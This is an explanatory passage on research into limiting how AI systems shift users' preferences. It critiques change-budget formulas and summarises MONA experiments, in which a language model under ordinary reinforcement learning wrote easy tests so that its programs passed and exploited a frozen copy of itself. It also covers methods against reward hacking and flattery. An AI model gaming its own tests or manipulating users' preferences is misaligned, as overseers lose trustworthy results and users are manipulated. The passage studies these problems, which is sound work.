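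The formulas also do something different from what their stated purpose suggests. Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, but it limits the size of the gap. Suppose δ is 5 and B is 12, and compare two systems that increase people's liking for a style by the following amounts above the baseline:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual change | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
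| Sudden change | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

The gradual change breaks the limit in the third week, but the sudden one passes. Capping how much the gap grows each week would match the stated purpose better. The sudden change then exceeds the budget in the fourth week, although people's preferences have stopped moving, because a lasting gap uses up more of the budget every week. Averages can also hide large effects. If a system moves half its users 10 points one way and half 10 points the other, Δₜ is zero.

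A harder objection to answer is that limits on change also block welcome learning. A rater who learns to spot invented links has moved away from the baseline, just like one who has acquired a taste for flattery. In their 2024 comparison of objectives, Carroll and colleagues found that when no effect on preferences was allowed, doing nothing was the only optimal policy in most of their examples.

Kanwal and Tran reply that the baseline should suit the purpose. For educational software, the baseline could be a human tutor, which would allow the software to change a student about as much as a tutor would. They accept that a baseline of no intervention is wrong when people are already on a harmful course, as in addiction. They add a rule that a system must not increase users' factual errors on average, which would help distinguish learning from being misled.

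A tutor baseline allows more learning, but somebody still has to decide that a tutor's influence is the right amount. Carroll and colleagues conclude that if developers can't say what "without the system" would mean for a product, they have more reason to be careful about its influence. They add that if the only policy every version of the user would accept is to do nothing, developers should ask whether to build the product at all.

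### Tests on language models

The closest test with a language model had no human raters, but the model could shape the standard by which it would be judged. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash write tests for a programming problem and then write a program to pass them. Another language model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The researchers told Gemini at the start that it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement.

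With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests that its programs could easily pass. Its reward was high, but the programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. MONA gives each step credit only for its own reward, which can include an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later, so writing easy tests earned no credit when the program later passed them. Over ten runs, the model trained with MONA received less reward than the one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning but wrote better programs.

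Similarly, a chatbot's early replies can raise the ratings of later ones by making users easier to please. MONA would stop crediting early replies for those later ratings, while still letting an overseer reward sensible planning. But the chatbot could still flatter users within a single reply, or gain reward by misleading the overseer about where a step will lead.

The overseer must also judge the plan without seeing its result. In another experiment, a frozen copy of the model finished the task, and approval was based on a score of the outcome. The trained model learned to exploit the copy. Rewarding a chatbot for users' satisfaction a month later would likewise base approval on an outcome that the chatbot can influence.

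Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA for later systems whose plans people could not reliably evaluate. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because it gives up useful strategies that the overseer doesn't foresee.

Other work on language models corrects the learner without measuring people. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues have a language model read a chatbot's replies during training and write penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. In counselling and creative writing, this let training continue longer before quality declined. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) describes a way to keep the mix of features that people preferred in the original data, so that repeated rounds of training don't exaggerate the most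 popular ones.

Both methods could reduce some influence indirectly, since a chatbot that flatters less gives users less chance to get used to flattery. But they act on the chatbot's replies, and a reply can avoid every listed habit and still change what its reader wants. Neither method compares people's preferences before and after they use the chatbot.
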